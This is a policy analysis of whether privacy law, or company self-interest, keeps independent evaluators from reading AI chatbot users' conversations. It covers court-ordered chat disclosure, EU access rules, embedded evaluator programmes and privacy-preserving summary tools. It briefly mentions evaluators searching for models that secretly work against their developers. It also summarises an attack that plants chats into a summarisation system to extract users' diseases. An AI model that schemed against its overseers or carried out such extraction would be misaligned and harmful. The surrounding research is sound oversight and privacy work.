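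An access order helps the researcher less than the provider, because a university that receives chats still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR and its own exception for sensitive data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require the researcher to be European, but access from the United States would be a third-country transfer. A commercial testing company would probably fail the requirement of independence from commercial interests. A non-profit evaluator that does research could qualify, though it would have difficulty if OpenAI had paid for the project.

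Eighty working days is about sixteen weeks. With time for objections and for preparing the data, a researcher might wait half a year. That delay would spoil a check on the newest model but matter less for a study of how dependence on a chatbot develops over a year.

It is also unclear which chats the DSA covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for some answers and writes others without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience. The designation does not appear to separate the product's functions, but they doubt that it covers every conversation. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service.

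A narrow reading would be a serious problem for the self-harm study. A user who asks ChatGPT to find information about overdoses may trigger a web search, but someone who confides in it every night may never do so, and her chats could fall outside the duty. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued since 2023 that ChatGPT belonged in this category, suggest that researchers could still request data about the chat function if it counts as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34, along with those of the service itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to answer many such questions over the coming months.

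Earlier requests give little guidance. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, has obtained vetted access and is using it to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites. The procedure can therefore work for a group outside a university. But researchers could study such an effect largely through counts of views and clicks. A request to read conversations about suicide would be a much harder test of the privacy safeguards, and we cannot tell from one success how many other applications failed.

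A separate rule requires platforms to let researchers collect data that are already public, without the full vetting procedure. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. A legal right to data can therefore take years of enforcement to become useful, even when the data are public. The public-data rule would be of little help with ChatGPT, since most of its conversations are visible only to the user.

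### Google's search records

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to open digital markets to competition, requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. Article 6(11) covers data on queries, rankings, clicks and views, but Google must first anonymise any personal data about its users. The dispute is about how much data Google may remove on privacy grounds, not whether it must share any.

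Google's initial dataset, offered from March 2024, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes these terms from the European Commission's later decision, and adds that the data were on average four and a half months old when a buyer received them. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's approach removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and rivals made no meaningful use of the dataset. Google had also excluded AI chatbots that offer search, so its privacy method was only part of the reason rivals made so little use of the data.

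After two years of talks, the Commission set the terms itself in a binding decision on 16 July 2026. Google must delete account names, internet addresses and the times of searches. It must also leave out unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names or bank account numbers. Every combination of location, device type and language in the records must apply to at least 1,000 users. Companies that receive the records must keep them separate from other data, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before getting access and at least once a year afterwards. They may use the records to improve their search services but not to train general-purpose AI models.

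Concern about privacy made the final decision much stricter than the draft. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that the draft had required groups of only 50 users and would have included the exact time of each query. Anyone with another dated record of a person's activity could have matched it to that person's queries. The final version also limits each chain of one user's linked searches to three. In 2006, journalists identified people in supposedly anonymous AOL search logs by reading long sequences of their searches.

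The EDPB influenced these changes but did not endorse the result. Its chair wrote to the Commission on 5 May that technical changes to the data had to be the main protection for users, and that contracts could reduce the remaining risk of identification to an insignificant level if a binding act imposed them (Talus, 2026). The protection covers only the people who search. If someone looks up a neighbour, the neighbour's data remain personal, and the GDPR applies to every company that receives them.

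The Commission accepted some of the EDPB's 33 comments, such as deleting search times and reducing the device types to three. Accounts of the decision do not mention another suggestion, to add random noise to the click data, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*. The lawyer in the title, Peter Craddock, thinks the EDPB let the Commission meet a looser standard than the one in the EDPB's general anonymisation guidelines, published in July.

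An AI company might hope to use the Commission's method to share its own chats with an evaluator as anonymous data. Talus warned that the measures might not be enough where legal or practical circumstances differ. They differ for a voluntary contract between a company and an evaluator, because no binding act supports it. The method also works poorly on chats. Most chats are far longer than a search query and contain many more rare words, so the filters would delete a large part of them. A limit of three linked messages would also prevent the evaluator from seeing a delusion develop over weeks.

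An evaluator would also be unable to get the records themselves. Only companies that offer search in the EU and had at least 50,000 monthly users there in the past year can apply, and they are not allowed to pass the records to anyone else. The Commission designed the access for competitors, in line with the DMA's purpose.

Google argues that the safeguards are still too weak. On 29 September 2026 it announced an appeal to the EU's courts, and a company director, Oliver Bethell, warned of "irreversible harm to user privacy", as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports. Google also asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google has a commercial interest in keeping the records from its rivals, but its objection has some merit. A query made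 entirely of common words can still be unique to one person, and the Wolters Kluwer commentary, which welcomes the stronger safeguards, also doubts whether they satisfy the GDPR.

If the order stands, Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). That is almost three years after the duty first applied. An argument about privacy helped delay useful data for most of that time, though privacy did not cancel the duty.

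### Twenty million chats for *The New York Times*

A copyright lawsuit has forced OpenAI to give outsiders access to users' chats, which safety evaluators generally cannot get. *The New York Times* sued the company in December 2023, and other publishers and authors have brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to search the chats for replies that reproduced their work.

The number of chats at issue fell during the negotiations. The newspaper demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports a later request for 120 million, which OpenAI answered with an offer of 20 million. The parties' sample was drawn at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It left out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's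 *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. In a filing of 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the claims, and that the publishers had conceded this. If so, the order exposed 20 million conversations, of which fewer than 2,000 were relevant. An evaluator who needs chats about self-harm would face the same objection.

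Magistrate Judge Ona Wang was not persuaded and ordered the full sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). He also rejected the claim that the handover would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Evaluators would recognise the advantage of a complete random sample over a collection of suspicious chats, because only the random sample can show how often ChatGPT reproduces an article, not just that it sometimes does.

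Privacy concerns affected how OpenAI handed over the chats. OpenAI removed or masked names and other identifying details, which it estimated would take about 12 weeks. Wang gave it seven days after that to deliver the chats (Tobitt, 2025, *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*). OpenAI also set up controls to stop the newspaper from copying or printing material that was not directly relevant. It says it has complied.

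Twenty million chats in 12 weeks is about 240,000 a day. At that pace, OpenAI could prepare the 300,000 chats in the self-harm study in less than two days, although setting up the process would take longer. Preparing the data is therefore not a prohibitive amount of work for a large AI company.

Once the chats were ready for one party, others could get them more easily. In a filing of 10 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) objected to an order to give the same 20 million chats to the plaintiffs in a related class action. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, from before it installed a filter against copying protected text. The parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards for these chats, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright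 cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic resisted less. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing, in its own litigation, to produce five million users' conversations whether or not they were relevant. Both Wang and the newspaper cited this against OpenAI. So two leading AI companies have found ways to give private chats to their opponents in court.

### What happened to Europeans' chats

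European users were treated differently earlier in the lawsuit, when the dispute was about storage. In 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. In June, OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) listed the affected products and mentioned no exception for Europeans. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, the company said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

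OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company still has to store some data from April to September of that year, but it announced that it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It didn't explain the exception. The likely reason is European privacy law, because all three have similar laws that limit storage and let people demand deletion. Still, an American court order appears to have overridden those rights for several months.

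The 20 million conversations come from an earlier period, so the exception does not settle whether they include Europeans' conversations. OpenAI has not addressed the question in its public accounts of the case.

The GDPR would not necessarily have kept European users' chats out of the American lawsuit. An American court cannot create a legal obligation under Article 6, and under Article 48 a foreign judgment has no automatic effect in Europe unless an international agreement supports it. But Article 49 allows a transfer that is necessary for a legal claim, and Article 9 has a matching exception for sensitive data. A European user's chat about depression could therefore reach a newspaper's lawyers more easily than it could reach a researcher who studies depression. Courts within Europe can also order disclosure, and Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*,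 finds that a person's conversations could become evidence in an ordinary divorce or employment dispute.

An evaluator cannot simply do what the newspaper did, because courts order the disclosure of evidence to people with a legal claim, and wanting to study a product's safety does not give an evaluator one. An evaluator could work as an expert witness for a family suing over a child's death and see the chats that the case required, but the court could bar it from using them in a public study.

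Courts also cannot order a company to produce chats that it never stored. The preservation order did not affect API customers who had arranged for OpenAI to keep no record of their conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company serious about privacy would not collect so much data. If AI companies followed that advice, a vetted researcher with a valid request under the DSA might also receive nothing. The DSA lets a company ask the regulator to change a request on two grounds, one of which is that the company does not have the data.

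## When companies refuse access, is privacy law the reason?

AI companies rarely cite privacy law when they keep information from outside evaluators. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Their clearest stated reason for withholding material is commercial secrecy. OpenAI's published list of what evaluators may see does not include users' chats, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's evaluators can see any.

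A company may have several reasons to withhold chats. Competitors could learn from them what customers use a product for and where it fails. The chats may also contain evidence for a lawsuit, or exchanges that would embarrass the company if published. Every extra copy of the data could be stolen, and preparing it takes staff time. A company sounds more responsible and less self-interested when it cites its users' privacy than when it admits to any of these motives. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check a privacy argument, although it may be true.

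### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The best-known dispute of this kind was about political advertising. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, for which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. The researchers could then look for political ads missing from Facebook's public archive.

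Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its research tools. The company said the extension collected information, such as usernames and links to profiles, about people who had never installed it. It also said it had acted in line with the privacy programme it ran under a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator.

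Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected that explanation in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Levine wrote that the order left Facebook free to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then Facebook had acknowledged that the order did not require it to act.

In the letter, Levine answered the legal argument but did not examine what the extension collected. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and said it did not collect private posts or information about friends. The researchers said the people whose names it collected were advertisers. Facebook may still have been sincerely worried about privacy, but it could not blame the FTC for its decision.

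Social networks had also argued that the GDPR stopped them from sharing data with researchers. In a report of 31 May 2022, a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, concluded that the GDPR allows such sharing if both sides take suitable precautions. The group drafted a code of conduct that describes the precautions and proposed an independent body to review researchers' plans. The draft might reassure companies' lawyers, but a code of this kind has no official standing under the GDPR until a data protection authority approves it.

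### The case for caution

Facebook had reason to be wary of academics. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The scandal led to an FTC investigation, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

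Chats carry a similar risk, because people write about friends, patients and spouses who never consented. But Kogan collected the data through his own company, not as university research, and at the time Facebook routinely gave app developers data about users' friends. If Facebook had checked his plans and made him work on its own computers, he would have found it much harder to pass the data on. The case is therefore a better argument for controlling researchers' access than for refusing it.

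Attackers can also target an evaluator that follows every rule. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March someone stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near-misses and increased its security spending.

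If an evaluator in that position had held 300,000 private chats, a more successful attack could have exposed people who had never heard of the evaluator. The AI company that supplied the chats would have had to answer to its users and perhaps to a regulator. Sharing chats is therefore a real risk, even for a company with nothing to hide.

### What evaluators are allowed to see

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a survey supported by the Mozilla Foundation, used documents and interviews with researchers to examine OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. It found that none of the six companies shared any information about usage trends. The companies also decided who got access to their models, so they could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

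Harrington and Vermeulen accepted that users strongly expect their chats to stay private, and recommended strict controls and possibly vetting for researchers who wanted usage data. But they considered the GDPR a smaller legal risk for people who study AI models than for those who study social media, because much research on models involves no personal data. They attributed companies' decisions to also withhold training data to competition and to legal and reputational risks. The legal risks they described came from copyright claims and illegal content, not privacy law.

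Companies have since become more open, mostly about their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Anthropic has also shared some information about users. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies, but Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results.

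In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements are public in some detail:

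| Arrangement | What the evaluators may see | What the company may remove from their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
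| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts from training and testing, and safety documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The first row suggests that METR may come across customer data at Anthropic, since a company would hardly need to remove such data from a report if the evaluator could never see them. The restriction may also be a standard precaution. A rule against publishing customer data is much less restrictive than a rule against reading them. An evaluator could examine chats and report how often a model encouraged self-harm without quoting anyone.

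OpenAI's assessors might also see some users' words indirectly. OpenAI gives them access to "training and evaluation data", according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These data may include some users' chats, because the company trains on many of them and has used old conversations to test new models. That would not give assessors the random sample of recent chats they need to measure harm.

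The evaluators' assignments partly explain why chats are missing from the list. Apollo Research is looking for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. None is studying whether ChatGPT harms lonely or suicidal users. OpenAI may have left out chats because nobody in the programme needed them, but OpenAI also had to agree to each assignment.

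### Redactions without a privacy argument

METR's first major report under its new access shows how much a company can withhold for reasons unrelated to users. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

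METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, repeated that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. The reply does not mention privacy. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify.

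Weaker privacy law would not have made that report more complete. But the missing evidence was about the speed of research, so privacy was unlikely to be an issue. The episode shows that commercial secrecy alone can keep important safety evidence from the public and Parliament. We can't infer from it how Anthropic would respond to an evaluator who asked for chats.

OpenAI has placed tighter limits on its evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the six-week project does not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research's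 staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It did not make a privacy argument, though it could have, because employees' messages are personal data too.

### Outsiders who already read chats

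OpenAI reportedly lets some outsiders read users' conversations. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes paid reviewers, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that they use anonymised chats to evaluate OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain in the chats.

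If these reports are right, OpenAI believes that privacy law allows at least some people outside its staff to read chats. The contractors are probably processors, so their legal position is simpler than an independent evaluator's. But an evaluator could act as a processor too, for a single study. OpenAI would then find it hard to argue that the GDPR allowed the contractors to read the chats but not the evaluator.

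But the arrangement may not be lawful. Constantin points to the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on telling people who will receive their data. If OpenAI has not properly told its users about the contractors, it might already be violating the GDPR, and adding evaluators would make any violation worse.

A company's promises to its customers can also rule out access, even if the GDPR would allow it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* says that the company does not keep eligible business customers' prompts or replies after processing them, and that its staff cannot review the content.

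Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics objected when the company asked a judge to keep descriptions of users' prompts secret on privacy grounds. Concord Music (2025) argued that the passages were general or anonymous and contained no sensitive information about users. This was one side's argument, not a ruling, but it shows why it is useful to check whether the material a company withholds would identify anyone.

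### How to tell a legal barrier from a pretext

The GDPR does not normally cover an American who talks to an American company's chatbot. If the GDPR were the main obstacle, evaluators should therefore find it much easier to get Americans' chats than Europeans'. But Sheahan and Carroll observed that outsiders generally cannot get real conversations at all. This suggests that something other than the GDPR is limiting access. However, a company may prefer one policy for all its users, and Americans have privacy rights and expectations too.

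Other evidence would also help:

| Evidence | Suggests a legal barrier | Suggests another reason | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal itself | It names a rule and says what would satisfy it | It mentions privacy only in general terms | No public collection of refusals |
| Response to a safer offer | The company agrees once evaluators work on its premises or see only coded chats | It still refuses | Companies admit evaluators to their premises, but have announced no such access to a sample of chats |
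| Treatment of other outsiders | Nobody outside the company reads chats | Contractors read them | Press reports about OpenAI |
| A regulator's view | The regulator agrees that the law forbids sharing | The regulator rejects the claim | The FTC's letter to Facebook, but no known equivalent for an AI company |

Cost alone is a poor explanation for a large company's refusal, since OpenAI prepared 20 million chats for its opponents in the copyright case. Fear of liability or embarrassment could still be a reason, because a company has the most motive to resist releasing the chats that would make it look worst.

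A refusal can also be sincere but legally mistaken, as some hospitals' refusals were. An AI company's lawyers may overestimate the legal risk while its managers welcome a reason to refuse. Even the company's internal emails might not show which motive mattered more. A formal request under the Digital Services Act would produce clearer evidence, because the company would have to give specific grounds for any objection.

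The new agreements may provide some evidence sooner. During its project, which starts in early December, Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and it has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. If either group asks for a sample of users' chats and OpenAI refuses, the public will at least learn of the refusal. But both are studying how models behave in training, testing and internal use, so they may never need users' chats.

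## Can evaluators learn enough without reading raw chats?

Outside evaluators can use summaries, totals and donated chats to learn what people use a chatbot for and roughly how often common problems occur. But someone still has to read some of the chats to confirm that a model encouraged self-harm, because automated judgements are often wrong. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but deleting the names from a chat is seldom enough to make it anonymous.

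### Personal for the company, anonymous for the evaluator?

The Court of Justice of the EU held in the Single Resolution Board case that the same coded data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) explain how to apply this. The sender should assess how likely each potential recipient is to identify someone by means it could reasonably use. For the data to count as anonymous for that recipient, the likelihood must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. A recipient identifies a person, even without learning her name, if it can tell her apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently.

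An evaluator that works on an AI company's instructions does not benefit from this. The EDPB assesses whether a processor's data is personal from the controller's position, so chats that are personal data for the company are also personal data for the evaluator. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* describes this as striking, because the Single Resolution Board had shared the comments with a processor, the consultancy Deloitte, although the court could not take that into account. For an independent institute, the assessment depends on the institute's own ability to identify people, so the same chats could be anonymous.

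The institute could still lose this advantage by sharing the chats. If it is likely to pass them to someone who might be able to identify the users, the EDPB considers the chats personal data for the institute too. That conflicts with the EDPB's wish for other researchers to be able to check a study's data. The Commission proposed a new definition of personal data, reproduced in the National Law Review, that would have removed this problem. Under that definition, data would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify someone. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the member states reportedly dropped the definition from their text.

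The EDPB accepts an evaluator's contractual promise not to identify anyone only as a supplement to technical protection. Anonymising chats is itself a use of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for it and, for chats about health, an exception under Article 9. A company that has no right to use those chats for a self-harm study therefore can't avoid the restriction by anonymising them for the study first.

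### Why deleting the name is not enough

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is the only midwife on an island, that her brother drowned in March and that she has hidden her debts from her husband. She never gives her name. The EDPB's draft has three criteria for anonymous data, and her chat fails all of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | The midwife's chat |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details that is unique to one person | An island has only one "only midwife" |
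| No linkage | No match with information about the same person elsewhere | A local newspaper reported the drowning |
| No inference | No specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual | The reader learns about her debts |

If the chat fails a criterion, the sender can still show that no likely recipient could identify the midwife. But even a foreign institute with good security could identify her, because the identifying facts are in the chat itself and anyone with a search engine could use them. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such searches cheaper and faster.

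A long chat may contain dozens of ordinary facts about a user, and a few can be enough to single someone out. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later repeated the analysis and got 63%.

A chat is more like a genome than a table of blood tests, because the content that researchers want to study itself carries identifying information, and nobody can remove all of it without damaging the data. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* discusses a hospital that sends genomes without names to an institute that has no key for linking them to patients. A patient may still be identifiable through a relative's genetic data, which neither organisation holds.

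Larger samples make it more likely that an evaluator will recognise someone. Suppose an institute had a one-in-1,000 chance of recognising the writer of each of the 2,000 flagged chats in the self-harm study. Its chance of recognising at least one writer would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Under the EDPB's draft, one identifiable person is enough to make the whole set personal data, unless the holder separates that person's chats from the rest. An evaluator that receives the flagged chats should therefore assume that the GDPR applies.

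The alternatives avoid this problem by showing the evaluator something other than a company's raw chats, or by using chats whose authors have agreed:

| Alternative | What the evaluator sees | What it cannot show well |
|---|---|---|
| Automated summaries | Descriptions and sizes of large groups of chats | Single cases and exact rates of harm |
| Sending the test to the data | Totals from the evaluator's own test | Whether the test judged each chat correctly |
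| Donated chats | Full chats from people who agreed | Harm to people who would not volunteer |
| Public collections | Full chats, often some years old | How current products and agents behave |
| Synthetic users | Full chats with an invented person | How often real users meet the problem |

### Summaries of a million conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the best documented of the systems that summarise chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

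1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

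Cost is not an obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. They tested its accuracy on invented chats whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% of ordinary chats in the correct category out of 20. For chats about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it put only 84% in the correct category out of 18.

Both figures measure whether Clio recognised what a chat was about. Studying self-harm requires judging how the model behaved, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests did not cover such judgements. It also says that the descriptions, which Claude writes, tend to be too harsh. For instance, Claude may describe a reply that merely agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure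 how common a harm is.

Cluster descriptions can leave out rare harms. The study of 300,000 chats would contain about 75 harmful replies. If these were scattered among clusters about grief, medication and school, the descriptions might mention none of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic evidently needs more detail for its own safety work than the privacy-protecting version provides.

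Outsiders used that version in a 2026 pilot, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each wrote questions that Claude answered about roughly 250,000 conversations. Stanford found that people gave Claude consequential work in more than half of them. Oxford studied how users felt, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic could not veto findings for being embarrassing. None of the three groups set out to measure a danger such as self-harm, so the pilot is good evidence that outsiders can study private chats this way but weak evidence that they can evaluate safety.

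The pilot also showed how hard it is to correct mistakes in the analysis when nobody may read the chats. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude users' chats, which are less casual. Anthropic removed the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had misled Claude. The work was also slow. The partnerships began in February, and two of the three groups had not finished their reports when Anthropic published its account in August.

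### Can summaries leak?

Clio did well in its developers' own privacy test. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to 1.5% after the first summary, and no final cluster description contained any such information. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project.

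Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found a much greater privacy risk by assuming a more active attacker, who plants his own chats among those the system will summarise. They built a local copy of Clio and added invented medical chats to real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. In a sample of 1,000 chats, he could extract it with near certainty for up to 65% of targets, depending on which models ran the system. With Anthropic's models the share was 17%. With 100,000 chats it fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

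Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider would not know when to plant the chats or what the researchers would ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the study, or an acquaintance, might know both. They did not attack the live system. Kairouz also works at Google, which has a rival tool. The danger to most users is probably very small. But the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so a company can't assume that summaries are anonymous because they look harmless.

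Anthropic plans to protect individuals better by substantially raising the minimum number of users in each cluster. This would make safety evaluation harder because it would hide more of the rare problems.

Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee by limiting how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Adding or removing that conversation can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that groups and summarises chats with this kind of guarantee, which does not rely on a model to leave out private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports its use on real requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana.

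No system of this kind can reliably reveal a harm that occurred in only one chat, because the guarantee requires the results to look almost the same with or without that chat. Such systems are much better suited to counting harmful chats. They usually add random noise to the total. With ε = 1, the noise typically changes a count by one or two, so 75 harmful chats might be reported as 74 or 77. The noise has to be larger if one person may have written many of the chats, but the count can still be useful for a fairly common harm.

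### Sending the test to the data

Medical researchers can avoid moving records in a similar way, called federated analysis. Each hospital runs the same program on its own patients' records and sends back only totals. If one hospital reports 40 deaths among 1,000 patients and another reports 90 among 3,000, the researcher can calculate an overall death rate of 3.25%, the same figure she would get by pooling the records. More complicated statistics may take several rounds. The Alzheimer's project that Eiss described had to do something like this when it analysed American and European DNA data separately.

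An evaluator could do the same with chats. It would write the self-harm test, the AI company would run it on 300,000 conversations, and the evaluator would get the totals. If several companies ran the same test, the evaluator could compare their products, which no company can do with only its own chats.

The comparison with hospitals fails because harmful chats are harder to count than deaths. Hospitals record whether a patient died, but deciding whether a reply encouraged self-harm takes judgement, and a model makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. In the running example, the software flagged 2,000 chats, of which about 75 were harmful. An evaluator that received only the number of flags would overestimate the number of harmful chats by a factor of about 27.

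Reading a small sample would correct most of this error. If the evaluator read a random 200 of the 2,000 flagged chats and found seven harmful ones, it could estimate that the full set contained between about 30 and 140. That range is wide, but it is far more accurate than a count of 2,000, and the other 1,800 chats would stay private. The evaluator would also need to read some unflagged chats to look for harm that the software had missed.

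An evaluator could read raw chats in a secure environment like those that the European Health Data Space will use for patient records. AI companies already have much of what they would need to set one up. OpenAI restricted copying and printing when it gave *The New York Times* access to 20 million chats, and METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops.

None of these arrangements avoids the GDPR completely. An evaluator that reads chats on a company's premises uses personal data. One that sees only totals may still share responsibility for the study if it decides the study's purpose and methods. The EDPB points out that the Court of Justice has treated an organisation as a joint controller of data to which it had no access. But as long as the totals are large enough, that evaluator would hold nothing that a thief could use to identify anyone.

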